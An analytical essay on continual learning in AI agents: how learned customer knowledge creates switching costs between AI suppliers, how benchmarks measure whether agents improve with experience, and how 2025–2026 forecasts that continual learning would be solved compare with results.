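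Rivals may also find another way to get the same improvement. Speech-recognition software once had to learn each user's voice, and the best-known product, Dragon, became more accurate the longer one person used it. Researchers then trained general systems on large existing databases. These could transcribe almost any speaker with little or no training on that person's voice, so Dragon's users no longer had much to lose by switching. Better base models could likewise make it easier to leave an agent that has slowly learned to write a decent invoice or review code, but they can't supply facts that exist only inside one company, such as the freight company's choice of customs broker.

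The flywheel has its own weakness, because competitors can query a shared model. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic got 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from competitors distilling Anthropic's models into their own. Anything a shared model has learned from all its users could leak this way. What an agent has learned about one customer is safer, since outsiders can't normally query that customer's agent.

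Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that data advantages also tend to lock customers in less than ordinary network effects do. Someone who quits a messaging service loses contact with everyone still on it, but the freight company can change its AI supplier without waiting for other customers to move. It loses only what its own agent has learned, and the size of that loss can be estimated.

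### A worked example of a switching cost

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm gives its AI agent 1,000 tasks a month, and each failure costs $50 to correct. The current agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks, so corrections cost $5,000 a month. A rival's agent knows nothing about the firm, so its success rate would start at 80% and rise evenly to 92% over six months.

During those six months, the rival would average 86%, or 140 failures a month instead of 100. The 40 additional failures would cost the firm $2,000 a month, or $12,000 in total. After that, the rival would fail on only 80 tasks a month, saving the firm $1,000 a month. The firm would need another year to recover the $12,000, so it would break even a year and a half after switching.

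In general, if the present agent's success rate is a, and the rival rises evenly from b to c over T months, then

further months to break even = T × (a − (b + c)/2) / (c − a).

The number of tasks and the cost of a correction don't change how long the firm takes to recover its loss, because they affect the loss and the later saving equally. A firm ten times as large would wait just as long, unless the rival agent learned faster from seeing more tasks. The wait depends heavily on the rival's final success rate. If it reached 94%, the initial loss would fall to $9,000 and the monthly saving would double, so the firm would need only four and a half further months. If instead the present agent improved to 92% in the meantime, the firm would never get its money back.

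Now suppose the firm can take its agent's notes along, so that the rival starts with some of the lessons.

| Rival's success rate at the start | Result of the first six months | Further months to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no notes) | $12,000 loss | 12 |
| 85% | $4,500 loss | 4.5 |
| 88% | No loss or gain | 0 |
| 90% (all the notes work) | $3,000 saving | 0 |

If the notes work fully and the rival starts at 90%, the initial loss disappears. Notes that close half the gap still remove more than half the loss.

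The example also shows what the present supplier gains by keeping the notes to itself. If the firm looks only one year ahead, switching to the rival without the notes would leave it $6,000 worse off, so the present supplier could charge up to $500 a month more than the rival and still keep the firm. With all the notes, the firm would be $9,000 better off with the rival, so the present supplier would have to charge at least $750 a month less than the rival. Control of the notes, which came from corrections costing $5,000, is therefore worth $1,250 a month to the present supplier.

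A rival has a reason to pay the firm's $12,000, since the firm would then find it expensive to leave the rival. Hagiu and Wright make a similar point about companies that have less data but more still to learn: they can afford to offer customers bigger discounts. They also warn that forcing companies to share data can hurt customers, perhaps partly because a supplier that expects to share what it learns with competitors has less reason to offer discounts in order to learn it.

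### Evidence that suppliers want to keep customers this way

AI developers have reason to worry about losing customers. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares. Companies must disclose serious risks in a prospectus, so they are more candid there than in their advertising. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of their contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic, meanwhile, had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it must pay for much of that whether or not customers stay.

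AI developers' revenue is also concentrated in a few large customers. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, found that the top 1% of business customers provide about 80% of business revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事* (陈, 2026) quotes him as saying that no other software category Ramp tracks is as concentrated. Because these few buyers provide so much revenue, a developer could afford to build a customized system for each of them.

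Cheap competition adds to the pressure. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer, and Amazon began offering it to cloud customers on 18 September, alongside Claude. 陈 reports that the price businesses actually pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68. In *Edition 15* of an AI newsletter, the analyst Nick Patience (2026) argues that open-weight models can limit what other suppliers charge without winning much of the market themselves. Suppliers facing this competition need to offer something a cheaper model can't, and detailed knowledge of the customer is an obvious candidate.

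This is evidence that companies have a motive to keep customers, but much weaker evidence that they would use learning to do it. Kahn describes Anthropic using contracts, with cheaper tokens for businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the company's business plan as using AI to build better AI, which would keep customers by giving them the best model.

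Some developers have been more direct about learning from customers. Jackson and colleagues describe Cursor's training loop and its interest in tailoring Composer to particular organizations, and Google sells adapters for Gemini. These services give customers a model that suits them better, which is reason enough to offer them. They would also make it harder for customers to leave, but neither company has given that as its purpose. The evidence for the flywheel is therefore fairly direct, but the claim that developers want customer-specific learning in order to keep customers is mostly inferred from their finances.

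Investors and analysts are much more confident. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months and asserts that switching costs don't fade in the same way. It argues that Claude Code has been integrated so deeply into customers' software-release and compliance systems that a change of model would not undo the integration. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says one of Anthropic's main hurdles is becoming so deeply integrated into its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible. Rolfes is describing what would make the shares a good investment, not showing that Anthropic has achieved it.

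Others are just as confident of the opposite. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Neither side gives figures for what it costs a business to retrain a new agent.

### What happened when a rival cut its price

In September 2026, OpenAI released new models at much lower prices, which provided a rough test of switching costs. Developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, could switch by editing a few lines of configuration. In the week of 7 to 13 September, they spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. According to 陈, Anthropic had led for the previous 133 weeks.

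Large companies moved more slowly because they had to repeat their security reviews and rewrite their workflows. Among the American businesses that Ramp tracks, 43.8% were still paying Anthropic and 39.8% were paying OpenAI. PitchBook is therefore right that switching costs exist. But repeating reviews and rewriting workflows would slow a company down even if its agent had learned nothing, so this episode doesn't show that agents' learned knowledge is already keeping customers from switching.

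Anthropic's results also suggest that many customers respond to model quality. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, to about 45% over the previous three months by Mowshowitz's figures. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. A seasonal dip in usage may also have contributed.

### Moving memories from one supplier to another

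Suppliers trying to win customers, unlike those that already have them, benefit when switching is easy. In early March 2026, Anthropic made Claude's memory free and added a way to import memories from other chatbots. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) describes the import as a simple copy-and-paste technique. Anthropic's slogan said that importing makes "your first conversation feel like your hundredth", as quoted in ITdaily's *Anthropic launches import tool to switch between AI platforms*. Anthropic evidently thought that the memories other chatbots had accumulated were keeping people with its competitors.

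The tool is mostly a prompt, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out. The user pastes Anthropic's prompt into the old chatbot, which then lists everything it has stored: instructions about tone and format, personal details, current projects, favourite tools, and corrections the user has made to its behaviour. The prompt includes instructions to keep the user's own words where possible and not to summarize. The user then pastes the list into Claude.

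This works well for a rule such as "put the day first". It can't transfer a skill that exists only in an adapter's weights, or anything the old chatbot fails to list, which may include the hidden parts of ChatGPT's memory. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* calls moving the saved context the main challenge in changing chatbots, which suggests the switching cost is already small for ordinary users.

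Google launched similar tools for Gemini on 26 March that import chat histories as well as preferences, according to Machine Herald (2026), a site of AI-written news summaries, which cites TechCrunch. It adds that OpenAI, whose ChatGPT led the market, had announced nothing comparable by then. This fits OpenAI's incentives, because the market leader has the most customers to lose. But Anthropic's tool is only a piece of text, so a user could presumably paste the same request into Claude and take the answer to another chatbot.

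Switching is easier for a business if the new model can use the old model's notes. In the banking experiment, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each did better with the other's lessons than with none. But Tablan and colleagues also cite an earlier study, MemCollab, which found that copying one model's memory to another can make the second perform worse than it would with no memory. The notes contained shortcuts that suited the model that wrote them. In the invented example, a rival given such notes would start below 80%, and the switch would cost more than $12,000. The firm would do better to test the notes on a sample of old tasks before moving everything.

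Using several suppliers also weakens lock-in, and cloud marketplaces make this easy because they offer competing models in the same place. According to Fried, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But a second supplier's agent learns little if it gets few tasks. If the firm in the example gave the rival a tenth of its work, and the rival needed the same number of tasks to learn, the trial would still cost $12,000, spread over five years. A firm that keeps its own file of lessons and lets both agents read it avoids most of this cost.

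### New base models

More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less, as Azhar noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026). Customers are therefore used to changing models, even if they usually stay with the same company. This is a problem for suppliers that rely on adapters to keep customers, because each new base model requires a new adapter.

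A new release is therefore a good time for a customer to switch suppliers. If the customer has kept its examples and corrections, a rival can train an adapter on them just as the current supplier can, and the two start from almost the same position. If only the current supplier has those records, it can retrain each new model on them and keep its advantage. Customers have more control with an open-weight model, because they can keep the base model as well as the adapter and run both wherever they like.

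Rapid progress can also discourage switching. If the firm in the example leaves its notes behind, it needs 18 months to break even. In that time, both suppliers would probably release several new models, and the rival's advantage of two percentage points could easily disappear. The firm might sensibly stay with a slightly worse agent, unless it could take its notes along and benefit from the better one immediately.

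## Tests of whether AI systems improve with experience

The example of a firm changing suppliers assumed that the new agent's success rate would rise from 80% to 92% as it got to know the customer. An ordinary benchmark can't show whether agents improve like this, because it scores each task separately and the agent starts every task afresh. Asawa (2026) argues in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that such benchmarks measure a fixed level of ability. Running the tasks one after another doesn't usually help, because benchmark designers choose varied tasks, and what an agent learns from one is seldom useful for the next.

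### How to measure learning

A learning test needs a series of related tasks, and the same system has to do them under two conditions. In one it keeps what it learns, and in the other it starts each task with no memory of the others. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference in score the gain. Since a strong agent has less room to improve, they also divide the gain by the room available:

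normalized gain = (average score with experience − average without) / (maximum score − average without).

Suppose the freight company tries two agents on the same invoices.

| | Without experience | With experience | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 82% | 2 points | 2/20 = 10% |
| Agent B | 40% | 55% | 15 points | 15/60 = 25% |

Agent A is the better choice for this month's invoices, but agent B learns more from the work. The company would miss that B learns more if it looked only at the agents' scores with experience.

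The test should also check for forgetting. If agent B spends a month on customs forms and its success rate on invoices then falls from 55% to 45%, it has lost two-thirds of what it gained. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) averages such changes over all the earlier tasks, a measure known as backward transfer:

backward transfer = average of (final score on an earlier task − score just after learning it).

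A negative backward transfer score means the system has forgotten some of what it learned earlier. Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks help with a task the system hasn't practised yet. In the bank customer-service experiment, the agent got better at cases it had seen before but showed little sign of forward transfer.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues published a benchmark in June 2026 with six series of tasks, each containing patterns that an agent can discover only by doing the work. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews and can run up to 15 trial queries for each. A correct answer scores higher if the agent used fewer queries. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these quirks may need one query, while an agent new to the database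 needs two or three. After question 20, the database changes. For example, updated electronics prices appear in a new column while the old column remains, so an agent that relies on its old notes will read outdated prices.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and memory system. The highest gain, 25.4%, came from the simplest method, keeping the whole history in the context window of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column of the table breaks this gain down by task, using values calculated from the benchmark's published totals.

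| Task | What the agent can learn | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales (12 rounds) | How demand grows by product and city | 71% |
| Querying a database (40 questions) | Where the data is and how it is stored | 25% |
| Monitoring radio channels (90 scans) | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs (19 issues) | How two code libraries are organized | 23% |
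| Predicting patients' survival (20 rounds) | Which traits matter across several medical studies | 7% |
| Playing poker (120 hands) | How each opponent plays | 3% |

The average depends heavily on the sales task, and would be about 16% without it. In that task, the agent sees only one shop's sales for the past year, and older data disappears from the company's system, so an agent can improve a great deal by saving the old files. Saving files is useful in an office, but it's closer to good record-keeping than to the better judgement an employee gains from experience.

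Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems is too broad. With GPT-5.4, the full history produced a gain of 20.1% and cost $18.40 for all six tasks. ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained only 8.6% and cost $62.80, but Mem0, which saves individual memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gained 20.2% at almost the same cost as the full history. These series are also short enough to fit in a context window. The full history of a year's work would be far too long, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which kind of memory would suit an agent that works for long periods.

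Experience sometimes made the agents worse. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) over 120 hands with no memory of earlier hands, but only 115 when it kept notes. Each opponent followed a fixed strategy, but the opponents changed several times, so notes about one may have misled the model about the next.

Agents also overreacted to recent results. In the sales task, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales for the next five years. A round later it decided this was too low and forecast growth of about 16% a year. In the medical task, an agent made the opposite mistake. It decided that relevant evidence it had seen in earlier studies didn't apply, and gave 28 different groups of patients identical chances of survival.

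The medical task also shows that gain can mislead when it is read without the score. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system on this task, yet its predictions were worse than using the study's average for every group. Its gain was large because its predictions without notes were even worse.

The benchmark has not kept up with new models. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both came out before the summer, are still at the top of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. The leaderboard also has no results for methods that change a model's weights, although Asawa plans to add some.

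### AgentCL

A learning test can fail because its tasks have too little in common. If the freight company's agent handles an invoice, then a job advert, then a retirement speech, even an excellent memory won't help much, so good and bad memory systems will get similar scores. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by controlling how the tasks in a series relate to each other. Its series cover coding, online research and reasoning about language.

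Shu and colleagues also built a memory system called MemProbe to find out which design choices matter. It filters out experiences that seem unreliable, then stores records of past interactions, general insights and reusable skills. The memory designs were hard to tell apart on ordinary series of tasks, but the controlled series showed much clearer differences in how well the agent learned new lessons with each one. On the ordinary series and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent perform worse.

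A controlled series of tasks shows how much a memory system can help when earlier work is relevant. Real work mixes related and unrelated tasks, so a company could see much smaller gains than a controlled test suggests. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents five series of 100 related subtasks and lets them edit their own skill files. It found that working through the tasks in order generally helped, but the gains varied widely between models and subjects.

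### EBR-bench

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models get better at one difficult task by repeating it. The models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorized good strategies during training. The part of the game used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. The models can read the rules and keep notes, and they are told that only their last few games will count.

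Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games. All three scored far below an expert, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

The agents made the same basic mistakes throughout. "Fatigue" removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and can play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and played fewer than eight rounds a day. The agents also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, even though their practice games didn't count. An experienced player's strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor note-taking was only part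 of the problem. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped more.

These results are now out of date. Since late July, Epoch AI has measured learning by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score after none, which is close to the gain measure. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models' learning scores in July were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two to three more.

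The models improved with experience even though their weights were frozen, because they wrote better notes. This gives some support to Lambert's view that better models of the existing kind will learn well enough. But their learning seems to level off early. Epoch AI also ran longer trials of 18 games, and stopped because the extra games made little difference. People can need dozens of games to master *Earthborne Rangers*, so they presumably keep improving for longer.

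The results also depend on how the software handles a long history. When the software summarized the history early, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points (nearly three objectives) higher, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Those differences are as large as most of the learning scores. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, said the agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping notes in order part of what the test should measure. This seems reasonable, but a company with a better note-taking system could then get better results from the same model.

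GPT-6 Astra improved on earlier models in an unexpected way. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page of that researcher's reports, Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. Epoch AI has since banned the card, although the best human player in its study had also used it. The ban makes the game a better test of general skill, but an employer would be pleased if a new employee found such a shortcut. Astra might have found the shortcut while reading the cards, so a perfect score doesn't show that it found it through practice.

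Epoch AI reports that leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. But these scores measure how well a model plays, and a model can play well without learning much from practice. Epoch AI stopped publishing charts of learning scores in September, and there seems to be no public learning score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When does changing the weights help?

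The tests so far compare ways of using text. Two studies from 2026 also test methods that change the weights, though mainly on small models. The November study by Mirtaheri and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from replaying past attempts in the context window, but it also gives results for an adapter alone. The table uses the best replay policy in each setting, and the adapters learned from rewards.

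| Setting | No learning | Adapter only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a code library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 39.4% | 39.9% |
| Managing files | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Repairing queries to a financial database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |

The adapter did better than the context window only on the financial database, by 0.4 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error. That setting had about twice as many tasks as the others, which may have given the training more time to work. On the same database, using both methods did 3.6 points better than using context alone. Across all four settings, adding an adapter to the best overall replay policy helped in only about two-thirds of the individual runs.

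In one task, the agent had to calculate each housemate's share of an electricity bill and request the money. With context alone, it succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and rarely checked the requests it had sent. When it also had an adapter, it succeeded in all 16 and checked its requests in nearly half of them.

A second way of training the adapter, on-policy self-distillation, did worse. Used alone, it lowered the average success rate from 28.8% to 27.1%, and success at managing files fell from 57.7% to 44.8%. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the teacher copy skips exploring because its context window already contains a successful attempt or feedback, and that the student learns to skip exploring too, even though it lacks that information.

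The weight updates were also expensive because they required repeated attempts at the same task. The agent made 16 attempts in parallel, an automatic grader scored each, and the training compared the results. In ordinary work, such as a freight company sending an invoice, the task is done only once. The company could run the extra attempts in a copy of its software, but it would need a reliable way to grade them and would have to pay for both the attempts and the training.

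*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July, covers a wider range of changes. It compares eight methods, mostly on the small model Qwen3-8B, and gives each the same computing budget within a test. The best method depended on what the model had to learn:

- **New skills.** The model practised using tools, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that disappeared after the biology stage. A form of self-distillation that uses the model's previous version as the teacher was the only method that finished at or above the starting score on all three.
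- **Changed facts.** The model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia without losing those that hadn't. GEPA learned the most new facts, but the model's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The self-distillation method that had preserved skills so well did more damage, cutting that score from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning brought modest gains on the new facts with less damage to the old ones.
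- **Weak patterns.** The model predicted from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. After self-distillation on several years of reports, it was right about 62% of the time on later years, while methods that rewrote the instructions got worse on them.

The first result is the best evidence here for changing the weights, because the model had to keep several unrelated skills. But GEPA carried a single set of instructions from stage to stage. A company could instead keep a separate skill file for each kind of work and load only the relevant one, which should prevent much of this forgetting.

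The share-price result is harder to interpret because the same model was right only about half the time on the years it had already studied. A lasting skill would be unlikely to work better on unfamiliar years than on familiar ones, so the 62% accuracy on later years may partly reflect which way the market moved then.

The results for changed facts support Abbas and colleagues' advice to keep these facts in documents, since updating the model's weights may also alter answers the model previously got right.

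Together, the studies suggest that changing the weights is most useful for habits and skills, when there is plenty of practice and a reliable way to score it. For facts about a workplace, storing them as text takes fewer resources and usually works better. The balance might differ for larger models, which make better use of notes but may also learn more from each weight update. Neither study tested a leading commercial model.

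### What the tests leave out

None of these tests lasts as long as a job. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays, in which an agent answers 934 questions and gets corrections along the way. Doubao (2026), a research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, built 134 tasks that each run for at least 12 hours, and some trials lasted more than 72. An agent that improves over three days may still fail after six months, when its notes contain thousands of lessons, many of them out of date.

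The feedback is also much clearer than most employees get. *Earthborne Rangers* counts objectives, and Mirtaheri and colleagues used automatic graders. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses professional tasks, which are closer to office work, but gives agents feedback based on a written marking scheme. In Continual Learning Bench's medical task, unusually, the agent never sees its score between rounds, and its gain was only 7%. That fits the idea that agents learn poorly from vague feedback. But the task was also very hard, and the gain in poker was even smaller, although the agent could see how much it had won.

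Researchers test for forgetting less than for learning. The July study checks whether a model keeps earlier skills and facts, but most of the other tests cover only tasks within one series. They could miss an agent getting better at handling a company's invoices while getting worse at something outside the series, such as refusing a dangerous request.

The tests also involve few other people. A new employee learns which colleague knows about customs, whose complaints are urgent and when a manager who says "fine" wants the work redone. They also earn colleagues' trust, so colleagues tell them things that aren't in any file. A benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring can't easily measure how well an AI system does these things.

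Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November trial of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, but a low score on such tasks doesn't show whether a model lacked ability or experience. To find out, Epoch AI would have to let the same agents work there for several months and compare them with copies that hadn't.

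## The prediction that continual learning would be solved in 2026

In December 2025, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that "probably continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. None of the models in Epoch AI's November 2026 trial met the standard expected of an employee.

### What Douglas said, and what would have counted

gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, a blog post, traces the remark to the podcast No Priors. The podcast's page for the episode lists Douglas among 15 people from the technology industry whose predictions for 2026 share a ten-minute segment, starting at 30:37. That is about 40 seconds each. Douglas used the time for several predictions, including the first test deployments of home robots, and didn't define "solved" or "satisfying".

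gu-log and Transformer soon quoted the prediction without the word "probably". Transformer added that some people online wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something that others didn't. They may have, but a hedged remark in a segment like this is weak evidence of a secret breakthrough.

A small play-money prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, did define what would count as a breakthrough. In October 2025, the market's estimate was 40%. To qualify, an advance had to make general-purpose LLMs better at learning from context, for example by helping them learn from mistakes during long tasks. It had to be a new idea, not just the result of more scaling, and an impressive paper such as *Titans* would not be enough.

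On a strict reading, Douglas's prediction comes true only if a general model's weights change because of the work it does after release, and the changes last without damaging its other abilities. On a looser reading, stored memory and frequent new versions are enough if the system gets better at its user's work.

### Amodei's "maybe"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Douglas's employer, Anthropic, had already expressed optimism about continual learning on the *Big Technology Podcast* on 30 July 2025. Fortune (2025) confirms that date, although Transformer places the remark in August. According to the transcript on The Singju Post, Amodei said that Anthropic had "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems", though later quotations omit the "maybe".

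Amodei compared continual learning to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but turned out to need only reinforcement learning. He sketched a similar solution with two loops. In the inner loop, a model learns during one episode of work and tries to do well in that episode. In the outer loop, the model learns across many episodes, which can change its weights.

He also argued that AI could transform the economy without continual learning. Ten million copies of a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, he suggested, would make many breakthroughs even if none of them could learn anything new. He saw no technical barrier to a context window of 100 million words, and thought the difficulty lay in serving such a model to users. Anthropic's models still offer 1 million tokens, less than a hundredth of that, so the engineering has evidently been hard or not worth the cost.

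Amodei became more specific in an interview with Patel on 13 February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He said that Anthropic was working on a single model that learns on the job, and that there was "a good chance" of solving this within a year or two. Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei's hunch, at about 50/50, was that it would take one to three years, and he was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten.

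That month Anthropic's chief executive also told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted continual learning was necessary. He said frozen weights had made alignment easier because every copy of an agent is in effect the same person. Although Anthropic was researching continual learning, he suggested that developers might one day keep AI systems safe "by not having them do continual learning".

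### Research aims, targets and products

Oak Lab has one of the most ambitious research aims in continual learning, though that does not mean a product is on its way. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded the lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

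They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent knows is therefore an approximation that it has to keep correcting. Sutton dislikes the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so that it can keep learning. But losing the ability to learn new things is a different problem from forgetting old ones, and Oak Lab has yet to show that its solution works in a system with close to a trillion parameters.

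Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, belongs in the same category. Sutskever agreed with Patel about the problem, but that isn't a promise of a product.

OpenAI has set dated targets for automated research, but not for continual learning. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a plan to build a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that he based the plan on continued scaling, particularly of the computation a model does while it works on a problem. That approach doesn't require the weights to change after release. According to Constantin, Sam Altman said on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI had reached the first target.

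OpenAI's released products, ChatGPT memory and dots, store what they learn as text. But in The Transcript Desk's 2026 interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois says continual learning is still one of AI's biggest unsolved problems.

Cursor's Composer was the only well-documented product from these developers and their rivals that changed its weights in response to users, and it learned from all its users together.

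### The forecasts side by side

Forecasters have used very different definitions. Patel, whose forecast Mowshowitz discusses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, set the demanding standard that an AI learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. After six months, an AI video editor would have to understand his channel and audience as well as a human would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Patel with an earlier date. *AI 2027*, on which Kokotajlo was lead author, describes a scenario in which the leading developer trains its best model almost without pause. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was talking about everything current agents lack, including better computer use.

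| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | When, and how likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The leading model's weights change daily | Early 2027, with no probability given |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a human | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The milestone in Patel's forecast | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents overcome all their main weaknesses | About a decade |
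| Prediction market | October 2025 | A major new idea improves how LLMs learn from context | 40% by the end of 2026 |
| Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" | "Probably" in 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | An AI editor matches a human with six months' experience | About 50% in one to three years |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skill files and context prove good enough | Expected to be clear "within the year" |

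Patel, Kokotajlo and Amodei were predicting roughly the same achievement, so their dates are the easiest to compare. Kokotajlo's date falls within Amodei's range, and Patel's is several years later.

Transformer also quotes Karpathy as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning, which sounds more optimistic than his estimate of a decade. Both could be true if the papers are hard to write, or if turning their results into reliable products takes years.

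Daily weight updates might arrive well before human-like learning does. Cursor was already updating Composer every few hours in March 2026, but Composer still didn't learn the way an employee does. In *AI 2027*, the daily updates come from nearly continuous reinforcement learning, which could use practice tasks rather than customers' work.

#### A very small survey

Subramani and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers for their 2026 essay series and published nine people's answers. Every question was optional, so some got only six or seven responses.

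Five of seven respondents put the chance of continually learning agents being widespread within three years below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. But four of six thought the first transformative AI systems would more likely than not be continual learners, and three of those four put the chance above 70%. The survey defined AI as transformative if it could do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs, or that earn more than half of all wages.

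The two results are compatible, because someone can expect continual learning to take more than three years and also expect transformative AI to depend on it. Working systems could also exist but not spread quickly. One respondent gave widespread use a 40% chance but would have given about 65% to working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another respondent expected a wait of 10 to 15 years.

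These numbers are useful mainly as evidence of disagreement. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. The survey had seven respondents, so one changed answer would turn "five of seven" into "four of seven". The respondents also disagreed about whether the definition covered skill files. Subramani and colleagues call their survey fairly low-effort.

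### Was Douglas right?

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the prediction has failed on the strict reading. No leading developer has announced a general model whose weights undergo lasting changes as it works for users. Cursor came closest, but its model, Composer, is only for coding, and it's unclear whether Cursor still trains it this way.

People who follow the problem closely also wrote about it as unsolved throughout the year. A conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) estimates that AI systems process hundreds of trillions of tokens a day in real use, and argues that developers don't use the lessons in those interactions. In August, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* discussed what would change once continual learning worked. In September, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers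 why superintelligence might still not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge included a failure to solve continual learning among the possible reasons, though he thought that outcome unlikely. Google's researchers still called LLMs largely static in late October.

A developer might have a better system that it hasn't announced. One survey respondent suggested that AI companies could be closer than outsiders think, because the agents they use internally may already share a lot through code and skill files. But that would be learning through text, so it would support only the loose reading of the prediction.

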